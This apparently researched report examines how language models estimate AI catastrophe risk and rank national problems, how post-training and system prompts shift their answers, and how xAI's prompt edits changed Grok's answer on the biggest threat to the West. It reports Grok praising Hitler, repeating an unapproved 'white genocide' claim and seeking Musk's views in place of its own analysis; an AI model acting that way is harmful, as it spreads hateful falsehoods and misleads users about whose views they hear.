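Newer models agree with each other even more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. Newer models didn't give higher estimates. They may agree more because they share more training text, including published surveys of experts. About 18% of the models' explanations used words such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher", so some models probably repeated what people had written instead of working out an estimate.

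More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2% for those costing $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may rate AI as more dangerous, but they could also have learned more of the literature that argues that AI is dangerous.

Chinese developers' models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. Their odds were 1.25 times as high, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. The evidence for this difference is weak. In a joint test of American, Chinese and other developers' models, chance alone would produce differences this large 6.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Even a real difference wouldn't show that Chinese models share the fears of people in China, because the study has no separate figures for Chinese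 researchers or the Chinese public.

### Loss of control, misuse and jobs

Kauk also asked what the most likely cause would be if the catastrophe happened, and offered four choices. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of default answers. They chose competitive pressure, such as an arms race, in 10% and accidents caused by poor organisation in 1%. They almost never chose malicious use by people.

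More Americans fear that people will use AI to harm others than fear that AI will act on its own to harm people, though majorities fear each, according to a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* In an October poll on specific dangers, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, 54% that economic inequality would grow and 33% that humans would go extinct, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans.

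In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

The contrast over misuse may come mostly from differences in the questions. The models had to explain a catastrophe that ends humanity's control of its future, while the public considered harm of any size. A person who worries every day about AI-assisted fraud might still think loss of control is the most likely route to extinction. The percentages aren't comparable either, because it is unclear what probability the third of Americans who see a "high risk" of extinction have in mind. Someone could reasonably call a 10% chance high.

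Experts who compared many AI risks also took misuse seriously. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over the next five years. The experts saw each other's reasons between rounds of judging. The five risks they expected to be most severe were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers deliberate misuse of AI. Dangerous capabilities, which tied for first, can cause harm through misuse, loss of control or accident, so the ranking doesn't show which of these the experts feared most.

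The experts also assessed smaller catastrophes than the one in the models' question, counting any that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale if no new safety measures were introduced. None of these figures are comparable with the models' 10%, which is for permanent ruin at any time in the future.

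### From a probability to a priority

A model that puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still rank AI below housing or malaria. To get from the estimate to a priority, one also needs to know how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could prevent it. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management that Saeri and colleagues cite, combines the first two by weighting a risk's impact by its likelihood. Lauderdale and Blumenau's account of government priorities adds the third. Together they give

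expected benefit of acting = p × h × r

where p is the probability of the harm, h is its size and r is the fraction of the risk that the action would remove.

Suppose two models both put p at 10% and h at eight billion deaths. One estimates that a billion dollars of safety research would remove a tenth of the risk, an expected benefit of 80 million lives. The other estimates that the research would achieve nothing. Only the first estimate gives good reason to fund the research ahead of almost anything else, and the second gives no reason to fund it, although both models gave the same answer to Kauk's question. Models could also give different weight to future generations, which would change h.

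The models in the forum test put AI risk near the top when they recommended careers, but rarely did so when they gave away money. The third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction also may not rank it above their other concerns.

Researchers could test whether stated probabilities reflect priorities by asking models and people for p, h and r for several risks, then asking them in a separate prompt to divide a budget between those risks. If the amounts rose with the product of p, h and r, a stated probability would be useful evidence about priorities. If a model gave AI risk a 10% probability and expected the money to help, but gave AI safety nothing, it would probably have picked up the 10% from surveys.

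Here too, importance ratings are a poor substitute for a forced choice. About eight in ten Americans call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. When a September 2026 poll asked people to choose between two goals, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35, so researchers could give the same models that choice for very little money.

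## How post-training moves a model's priorities between groups

Developers influence a model's answers most directly through post-training, so it may explain why assistants resemble some groups more than others. Most research on it measures models' positions on issues. Only a few experiments come closer to measuring priorities, by having models choose between causes or outcomes.

### How a ranking could change

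Post-training usually starts by training the model to imitate example answers. Suppose a base model completes "The biggest problem facing the country is" with "the economy" half the time, and with housing, crime or immigration the rest. If the example answers mention housing more often than the base model does, the model will start to mention it more often too. Paid contractors write some of the examples, but many come from other language models, and the new model picks up those models' tendencies.

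In the next stage, people or models compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry method, which Lauderdale and Blumenau also used to rank their 41 problems:

P(judge prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 60% of judges prefer an answer that puts jobs first to one that puts climate change first, the two answers' scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

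The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe a common version of this training, which amounts to maximising

average r − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

where KL is the same measure of difference that the Jensen-Shannon distance uses, and β is the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the old odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores.

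Suppose the old model put jobs first as often as it put climate change first, and the judges put jobs first 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 1, the new model also puts jobs first 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model puts jobs first 98% of the time. A modest majority among the judges can therefore lead to answer collapse in the model, though real training only approximates this exact solution.

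Written principles can replace some of the human judges. A principle about considering people in poor countries could move hunger up a model's ranking, and one about avoiding controversy could move immigration down. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was trained with some principles about non-American perspectives, yet its answers were still closest to those of Americans and similar publics. They didn't test the model without those principles, which might have kept its answers from being even closer to Americans'.

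Training can also teach a model to hedge, for instance by listing ten problems without saying which matters most. This may hide the model's ranking without changing it. In the Effective Altruism Forum test, the models mostly hedged about the best jobs until the prompt required them to pick an answer. Most then put catastrophic risks near the top.

### What OpinionQA found

The best-known evidence that post-training moves a model between groups comes from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, which thousands of Americans answered between 2017 and 2021. The researchers sorted the respondents into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and party. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions, without assigning a persona, and used the Wasserstein score to compare the models'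 answers with each group's.

The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's later post-trained models were closer to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. The table shows scores for two base models and two post-trained models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, post-trained) | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, post-trained) |
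|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Less than high school | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

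text-davinci-003 matches every group less well than davinci does, but the difference is smaller for liberals (0.05) than for very conservative people (0.11), so it is a little misleading to say that it moved towards liberals. Its match with liberals is 0.06 better than its match with very conservative people, which is about a fifth of the distance between adjacent options on a four-option question.

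Answer collapse explains part of the fall. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's answers to each question with the group's most popular one. The answers of text-davinci-003 closely matched these simplified versions of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, though many Democrats disapproved of him on some things. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar loss of resemblance in moral values. DaVinci3, which the study's researchers believed had learned from human feedback, was further from human groups than earlier models were.

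The post-trained OpenAI models resembled groups similar to the people who supplied OpenAI's feedback. According to a paper by the company, these workers were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. The models matched older people poorly. This suggests that the workers passed their opinions on to the models, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

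The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-003 also isn't a true before-and-after test, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which it had built on a base model other than davinci. AI21's two models are a better pair because the second is a post-trained version of the first, although the first may already have had some post-training. Santurkar and colleagues describe the second as behaving much like a base model, and it is still closest to moderates and people with little schooling. But its match with very conservative people fell by 0.027 and its match with liberals rose by 0.002, a smaller shift in the same direction as in OpenAI's models.

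The tilt varies by subject. On religion, for example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. Persona prompts didn't remove the tilt. On 500 contentious questions, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for similarity to liberals when the prompt described it as a liberal, and 0.748 for similarity to conservatives when described as a conservative.

Most OpinionQA questions measure positions, beliefs or experiences, but a few come close to measuring priorities. For example, respondents rate how much of a problem made-up news is, or doctors who order unnecessary tests. They also say how much priority foreign policy should give to preventing terrorism or limiting North Korea's power, and how much they worry about losing a job or being the victim of a mass shooting.

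Santurkar and colleagues report results by topic, but not for these questions as a group, so their findings don't show that post-training shifted the models' priorities. If it did, the change should appear in the problems that divide the parties in Pew's 2026 figures, such as climate change and immigration. The OpinionQA questions would be a weak test because respondents rate each problem separately.

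### Were the base models guessing?

The base models may never have meaningfully resembled low-income Americans. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to favour certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A". Once the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options, the answers were close to random. Random answers are spread evenly over the options, so a model that answers randomly will seem to resemble whichever group's answers are most evenly divided.

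One result in OpinionQA fits this explanation. The smallest model, ada, has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), compared with davinci's 175 billion. It matched every ideological, income and education group better than any of the other eight models did. Ada was also the weakest model, so better knowledge of Americans is unlikely to explain the match.

The base models also assigned 13% to 21% of their probability to the option to refuse a question, although people refused only about 1.5% of the time. Random guessing would assign it 20% on a question with four other options.

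If the base models were mostly guessing, OpinionQA can't show that post-training replaced one group's opinions with another's. Post-training may have taught the models to answer the questions rather than guess, and their lean could have become visible only then. The same doubt applies to the shift from Nigerian to American opinions in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*.

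### Training text or post-training?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's political lean comes from its original training text or from post-training. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attributed their models' budgets to the training data, but they tested only finished assistants. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) compared assistants with base models, and people sometimes cite its results as evidence that post-training creates a left-wing lean.

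Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. These tests measure positions rather than priorities. Most of the tests placed the models left of centre, although the Nolan Test classified most models as centrist. He also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Their scores were close to the centre and nearly the same as random answers would produce.

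Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. Even replies that seemed usable were often hard to interpret. GPT-3.5, which matched the replies to the tests' options, agreed with Rozado's own reading 56% of the time for base models and 93% for chat models. A score near the centre could also mean that left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out.

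He therefore leaves open whether models learn a left-wing lean from their training text but show it only once post-training teaches them to answer questions. He also suggests that ChatGPT may have spread its lean to other companies' models, because developers used its answers as training examples, though he doubts that this explains the lean of all 24 models.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of English training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They excluded datasets of code and mathematics. The table shows their results for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions.

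| OLMo 3 training data | Documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Main training text | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Higher-quality text used later | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preference judgments | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Political documents make up a smaller share of the post-training data than of the pre-training data, but they lean further left. The pre-training data for two other models also leans left, with 2.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one for Falcon 2 and 2.6 for Pythia. The actual imbalance may be larger, since the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

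The researchers then measured the models' positions on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, covering eight policy areas. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times in different wordings. All the versions of OLMo 3, from the base model to the finished assistant, leaned the same way in each area and differed only in how strongly. For example, they all favoured more social welfare and environmental protection and opposed restrictive migration policy.

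This is better evidence about base models than Rozado's because the wordings included negated and reversed versions of each statement, so a model that guessed or agreed with everything should average about zero. OLMo 3's base model leaned clearly one way in six of the eight areas, so it probably learned at least the direction of those positions before post-training.

OLMo 3's positions also closely matched those in its training data. Across the eight areas, the base model's positions had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main training text, and the positions of the version trained on example answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the examples. The correlation for Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

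These correlations can't show which data shaped the model. The original training texts for the three models correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, even though the researchers had chosen models whose data didn't overlap. OLMo 3's positions would therefore probably correlate almost as strongly with Falcon's training text as with its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish causes.

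This study's closest measure of priorities is a comparison of topics in left-leaning and right-leaning documents, which shows how prominent each topic is in the text. Both kinds of document often discussed the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents gave more attention to affordable housing, renewable energy, gender equality and minority rights, while right-leaning ones gave more to taxes, markets, Christianity, gun laws and law enforcement.

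Because the training text contains more left-leaning documents, a model that ranked topics by how often they appear there might put housing above taxes. That would fit the high housing shares in the Spanish and German budgets, but nobody asked OLMo 3 which of these topics matters most. A topic can also appear often because people disagree about it, so its frequency in training text is only a rough guide to the priorities a model might learn.

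### Following the change through training

Bhatia and colleagues tested the effect of post-training more directly by training the same base models on different example answers. They used four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 open questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed, so the study measures positions rather than priorities.

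The choice of training examples made a large difference. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, a Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often. It reached that level within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive of immigration but hardly more neutral.

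The models imitated their training data. Of the relevant examples sampled, 72% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views, so a developer can pass on GPT-3.5's tendency to hedge without intending to. If hedging spreads this way, several companies' models might all avoid naming a most important problem because they were trained on the same earlier chatbot's responses.

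The next stage, training on preference judgments, had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular datasets and concluded that models' positions changed little or not at all. However, their own figures show that one method, SimPO, increased support on climate change by 27 points, mostly by replacing neutral answers. That increase is larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

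They attribute the generally small changes to the fact that both answers in a pair usually take the same position and differ mainly in style or length, so the judges' choice carries little information about politics. The same should apply to priorities. If both answers put the economy first, a judge who cares most about the climate can't teach the model to put the climate first by choosing between them.

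To see what stronger signals would do, the researchers created pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They marked the supportive answers as better in one version of the data and the opposed answers as better in the other. The results for immigration depended on the method:

- PPO, which uses a reward model and the penalty described earlier, changed support by no more than two points in either version. A weaker penalty allowed more change.
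- DPO, which learns directly from the pairs without a separate reward model, greatly strengthened support that the model already had. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only partway.
- SimPO, which largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin, increased support by 15 points when the data favoured it.

So the people who judge answers may have less influence than the people or models that write the examples, at least with ordinary datasets and small open models. Large companies collect their own judgments and use other methods, so their results could differ.

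These findings are compatible with Ceron and colleagues'. A base model's training text can make it lean in a certain direction, while the example answers determine how strongly it leans and how often it stays neutral. The evidence for the effect of the examples is stronger, because Bhatia and colleagues changed them while keeping the base model the same. None of these studies changed the political content of the training text while keeping the post-training the same, which would be far more expensive.

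### What reward models prefer

If human judges do pass on their views, those views should show up in the reward models trained on their judgments. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. A reward model only scores the answers it is given, so it can't refuse a question. Elle converted the scores for each question's answers into shares that add up to 1 and compared them with the answers of the same 60 groups of Americans.

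The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and people who supported neither main party were also among their better matches. This is nearly the opposite of the educated, liberal tilt in OpenAI's post-trained models. The group rankings were fairly consistent across the seven reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67, but were much more consistent for income (0.91) than for education (0.42).

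Guessing may again explain these matches better than the trainers' backgrounds do, since the people who trained these models are unlikely to have been mostly Southerners with little schooling. Within each of those four categories (region, education, income and party), the group that Elle's reward models matched well is also the one that ada matched best. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores will have nearly even shares, so it will seem to resemble the groups whose answers are most divided. Elle's results therefore don't rule out that human judges pushed OpenAI's models towards liberals, and the study doesn't include OpenAI's own reward models.

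Researchers could test priorities simply by having a reward model score the sentence "The most important problem facing the country is inflation", then replacing inflation with crime, housing and other issues. The scores would show which answers training with that reward model encourages, although researchers would need to check that the model wasn't just rewarding longer or more common phrases.

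### Retraining a model on purpose

Developers can also deliberately shift a model between groups. Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages from left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers, and another on about 32,000 right-leaning ones. Their test results moved left and right respectively. A third version, trained on material meant to reduce polarisation, scored nearer the centre. The training took little computing power, but the tests again measured positions rather than priorities.

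Retraining can also change a model's priorities. In *Story Imprinting*, training on short stories made GPT-4.1 much more likely to choose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today. This result covers only one choice between two causes, so it doesn't show where the model would rank issues such as inflation or crime.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to move a model towards the preferences of a broader public. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to give each outcome a score, or utility. This is closer to measuring priorities than an opinion survey is, because the model has to pick one outcome over the other. They then simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who represent the wider population, and retrained a model to make choices like the assembly's. This reduced the model's political bias,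 including in situations that weren't in the training.

The main weakness of this approach is that a language model simulated the citizens. The retrained model therefore moved towards another model's predictions of Americans' preferences, and those predictions may be wrong. A simulated assembly could pass on errors like those Kim and colleagues found in models' predictions of Americans' climate opinions. Real citizens would be a better source of preferences, and comparing the retrained model with a separate sample of the public would show whether it had moved towards the public's preferences.

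Nobody seems to have measured how the same model ranks a full list of national problems before and after post-training. OLMo 3 would be a good candidate because researchers can test each stage. They could give every version the opening of a sentence about the country's most important problem and record the probability of each possible ending, which works even for a base model that can't follow instructions. They should then compare those probabilities with Gallup's national results and with an even split between all the problems. If the base model were closer to the even split than to any country's results, a later move towards American priorities would have started from near-random answers rather than from another population's priorities.

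## How Grok's answer on the biggest threat to the West was changed

Companies can also change a finished model's answers by rewriting its system prompt. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X, began giving a different answer overnight on the biggest threat to the West. A change to the system prompt is the most likely cause.

### From misinformation to birth rates

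xAI launched a new version, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July. The next day, an X user asked what was "currently the biggest threat to western civilisation" and how Grok would mitigate it. Grok's answer was "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", according to the Latin Times (2025). It cited the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks, a list of top risks by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, and several governments' threat assessments. Its suggested remedies included teaching media literacy and regulating social media. Grok described climate change and AI as severe threats too, but more external or long-term, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His ‘Idiotic’ New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025).

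Musk replied on X, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a new version of Grok answered the same question the next day with "sub-replacement fertility rates". This means that women have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep a population the same size without immigration.

The question measures a priority because it asks for the single biggest threat. Most later accounts shorten Grok's first answer to "misinformation", but Grok gave polarisation as the threat and misinformation as its cause. Surveys usually list the two separately, so the label chosen affects which group the answer seems to match.

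### The experts behind the first answer

Grok's main source was the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*. The Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, surveyed 909 people from its own networks in September and October 2024. The respondents were a small professional elite, of whom 36% worked in business, 19% in academia, 17% in government, 13% in civil society and 12% in international organisations. About 40% lived in Europe, 16% in North America and over 40% elsewhere, and 61% were men.

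Respondents chose which of 33 risks they considered most likely to cause a global crisis in 2025. They also rated from 1 to 7 how severe each risk would be over the next two and ten years. In a separate survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders in 121 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. The table shows where misinformation and disinformation ranked on each question.

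| Respondents | Question | First place | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and leaders | Most likely global crisis in 2025 | Armed conflict (23%) | 4th of 33 |
| Experts and leaders | Severity over two years | Misinformation | 1st of 33 |
| Experts and leaders | Severity over ten years | Extreme weather | 5th of 33 |
| Business leaders in Germany | Biggest threats to the country | Labour and talent shortages | 4th of 34 |
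| Business leaders in Canada | Biggest threats to the country | Economic downturn | Joint 5th of 34 |

The Forum's experts ranked misinformation first only when rating threats over two years. The user had asked about the biggest threat "currently", and the closest survey question was about 2025. On that question, the experts ranked armed conflict first and polarisation, the threat Grok named, fifth. So Grok's answer drew on the experts' concerns but didn't match their answer to the most similar question. The survey also asked about the world rather than the West.

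The experts were unlikely to choose low fertility because it wasn't on the list, although they could write in a risk of their own. The Forum treats changes in fertility and ageing as a "structural force" that influences risks. The nearest listed risk is probably a shortage of workers, which ranked close to last as a global crisis for 2025. But business leaders in Germany, Austria, Greece and Ireland ranked labour and talent shortages first. Their main worry is arguably closer to Grok's second answer than to its first.

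### Musk's view and the public's

The second answer matches a view that Musk has expressed for years. In 2022, he called population collapse from low birth rates "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Prosperity—Not Poverty—Collapses Birth Rates* (2026). The United Nations disputed that fertility had collapsed or would soon collapse, but it recognised a large fall, from about five births per woman in 1950 to 2.3 in 2021. Musk repeated his warning in October 2026, writing that low fertility means "entire countries and cultures will go extinct forever", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Declining Birth Rates Could Threaten Entire Civilisations* (2026).

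Pronatalists, who want people to have more children, share Musk's concern about birth rates. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) and eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) both connect the new answer with that movement. The match with pronatalists is based on their best-known cause and not on a survey like the one that can be used to check the match with the Forum's experts. Musk hasn't always put birth rates first. The Daily Beast reports that he has also named Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threat to Western civilisation.

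Neither answer resembles what Western publics name as their country's most important problem. In Gallup's 2025 survey, Americans named politics most often, while the Irish named the cost of food and shelter. None of Gallup's 12 categories is about birth rates. The category closest to misinformation is the media, which less than 1% of people in the median country named. A model that always gave either answer would have a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from a typical public, out of a maximum of 1.

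That comparison depends on how one classifies Grok's first answer. If polarisation counts as a political problem, it falls in the same category as the most common American answer. Some people, such as the Germans who named pensions as a main problem, also worry about the effects of low birth rates without naming the cause. A question about threats to a civilisation probably leads people to think further ahead than one about their country's problems today. Nobody seems to have asked a Western public the question that the X user asked Grok.

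### Testing Grok with its old instructions

The New York Times later tested how xAI's instructions had changed Grok's answers, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets other software use the model. To recreate Grok's earlier behaviour, they inserted the system prompts xAI had used on different dates before the questions.

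One of the 41 questions was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". By 6 July, xAI had changed the prompt to tell Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. This question is about a disputed fact and others are about positions on issues, so the 41 questions provide little evidence about Grok's priorities. They do show how much a prompt can change its answers.

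By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. That makes at least 21 shifts to the right and about 14 to the left. A single left–right score would hide much of this change because the shifts partly cancel out.

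The changes also moved Grok's answers in different directions over time. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, the first update after those posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed that shift days later. Grok named misinformation on 10 July, which seems to fall between the two updates. That answer, which annoyed Musk, may therefore have come from a version that lasted only a few days, so it isn't a reliable guide to Grok's earlier priorities.

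The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that doesn't have the instructions xAI uses on X. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, though eWeek reports that the Times also cites studies in which both of those chatbots lean left. The comparison suggests that much of Grok's slant on X came from the instructions rather than the training.

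### What probably changed the answer

Brookings instead attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning, a form of further training, but gives no direct evidence. A new system prompt is more likely, because one night would be very little time to retrain, test and release a large model, and the Times also produced large shifts by changing the instructions. However, Grok 4 had launched only the day before, and a change of model could explain some of the differences users saw that week.

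The 11 July instructions that journalists quote told Grok to act more independently and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". This could explain why the first answer disappeared, since Grok had based it on published reports. But the quoted instructions don't mention birth rates, so they don't explain why low fertility replaced it.

Grok may have picked up the new answer from Musk's posts without any instruction about fertility. According to an xAI explanation quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. On 12 July, the day after the fertility answer appeared, xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. eWeek gives a different explanation, that a July update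 told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts.

Chance could also have contributed, because news reports quote only one reply from each day. If Grok was already naming fertility in one of every ten replies, its answer could have switched without any update. Because xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, researchers could easily test this by asking the original question a hundred times with each July prompt, with and without access to X, and counting how often each threat came first.

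The exact cause of the fertility answer remains uncertain, but the Times's test shows that an operator can substantially change a model's answers in days by editing its instructions, without retraining it. *Don’t Change My View* (2025) points out that this takes little effort, though whether a prompt can make a model hold a consistent ideology is still an open question. Users can easily mistake the result for the model's own character. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users usually can't see these instructions and that several people or companies may be able to change them. In May 2025, for example, an xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions without approval, and Grok repeated the claim publicly until xAI removed the line.

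A finding that "Grok" resembles some population therefore applies to one product on one date, and may not apply to the same model elsewhere. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán gave Grok-4 their own system prompt when they asked it to divide the Spanish and German budgets, so their results don't show how Grok on X would have divided the money.

### xAI's aim of neutrality

xAI's stated aim is for Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and parts of its case are reasonable. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and the first answer did rely heavily on the views of a small elite. An instruction to question such sources isn't partisan in itself. xAI also published its prompts and told Grok not to adopt Musk's opinions, which few companies would have needed to do but which does fit the stated aim.

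Replacing the experts' concern with the owner's didn't make the answer more neutral. The 12 July instruction didn't settle the matter either, because three days later xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

Musk's control over Grok was also limited. Shortly after the July changes, Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in blaming the deadly Texas floods on Donald Trump's cuts to the weather services (Berkowitz, 2025). When Brookings gave Grok two political quizzes later that year, one showed a clear move to the right since earlier tests, but the other classified it as an "establishment liberal".

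### Grok in 2026

xAI has continued to promote Grok as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots. In Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a company spokesperson calls Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" and says xAI designed it to pursue "maximum truth". Musk shared examples in which it answered "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered "yes". Musk chose these examples himself, and they show Grok's positions rather than its priorities.

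In June, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to several models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and classified the arguments in their answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were purely left-leaning. Schaul used the API with his own short system prompt, which set only the length and style of the answers, so the test, like that of "Unprompted Grok", mostly measured the model without xAI's instructions for X.

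Grok's answers also came to depend more on the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February with Grok 4.3 in July, in conversations where users revealed their views on abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 was more likely to answer conservatives. The audit then tested several chatbots on gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned. Only Grok's answers matched the politics suggested by the users' views on abortion. If Grok's priorities adapt in the same way, two people who ask about the biggest threat to the West on the same day could get different answers.
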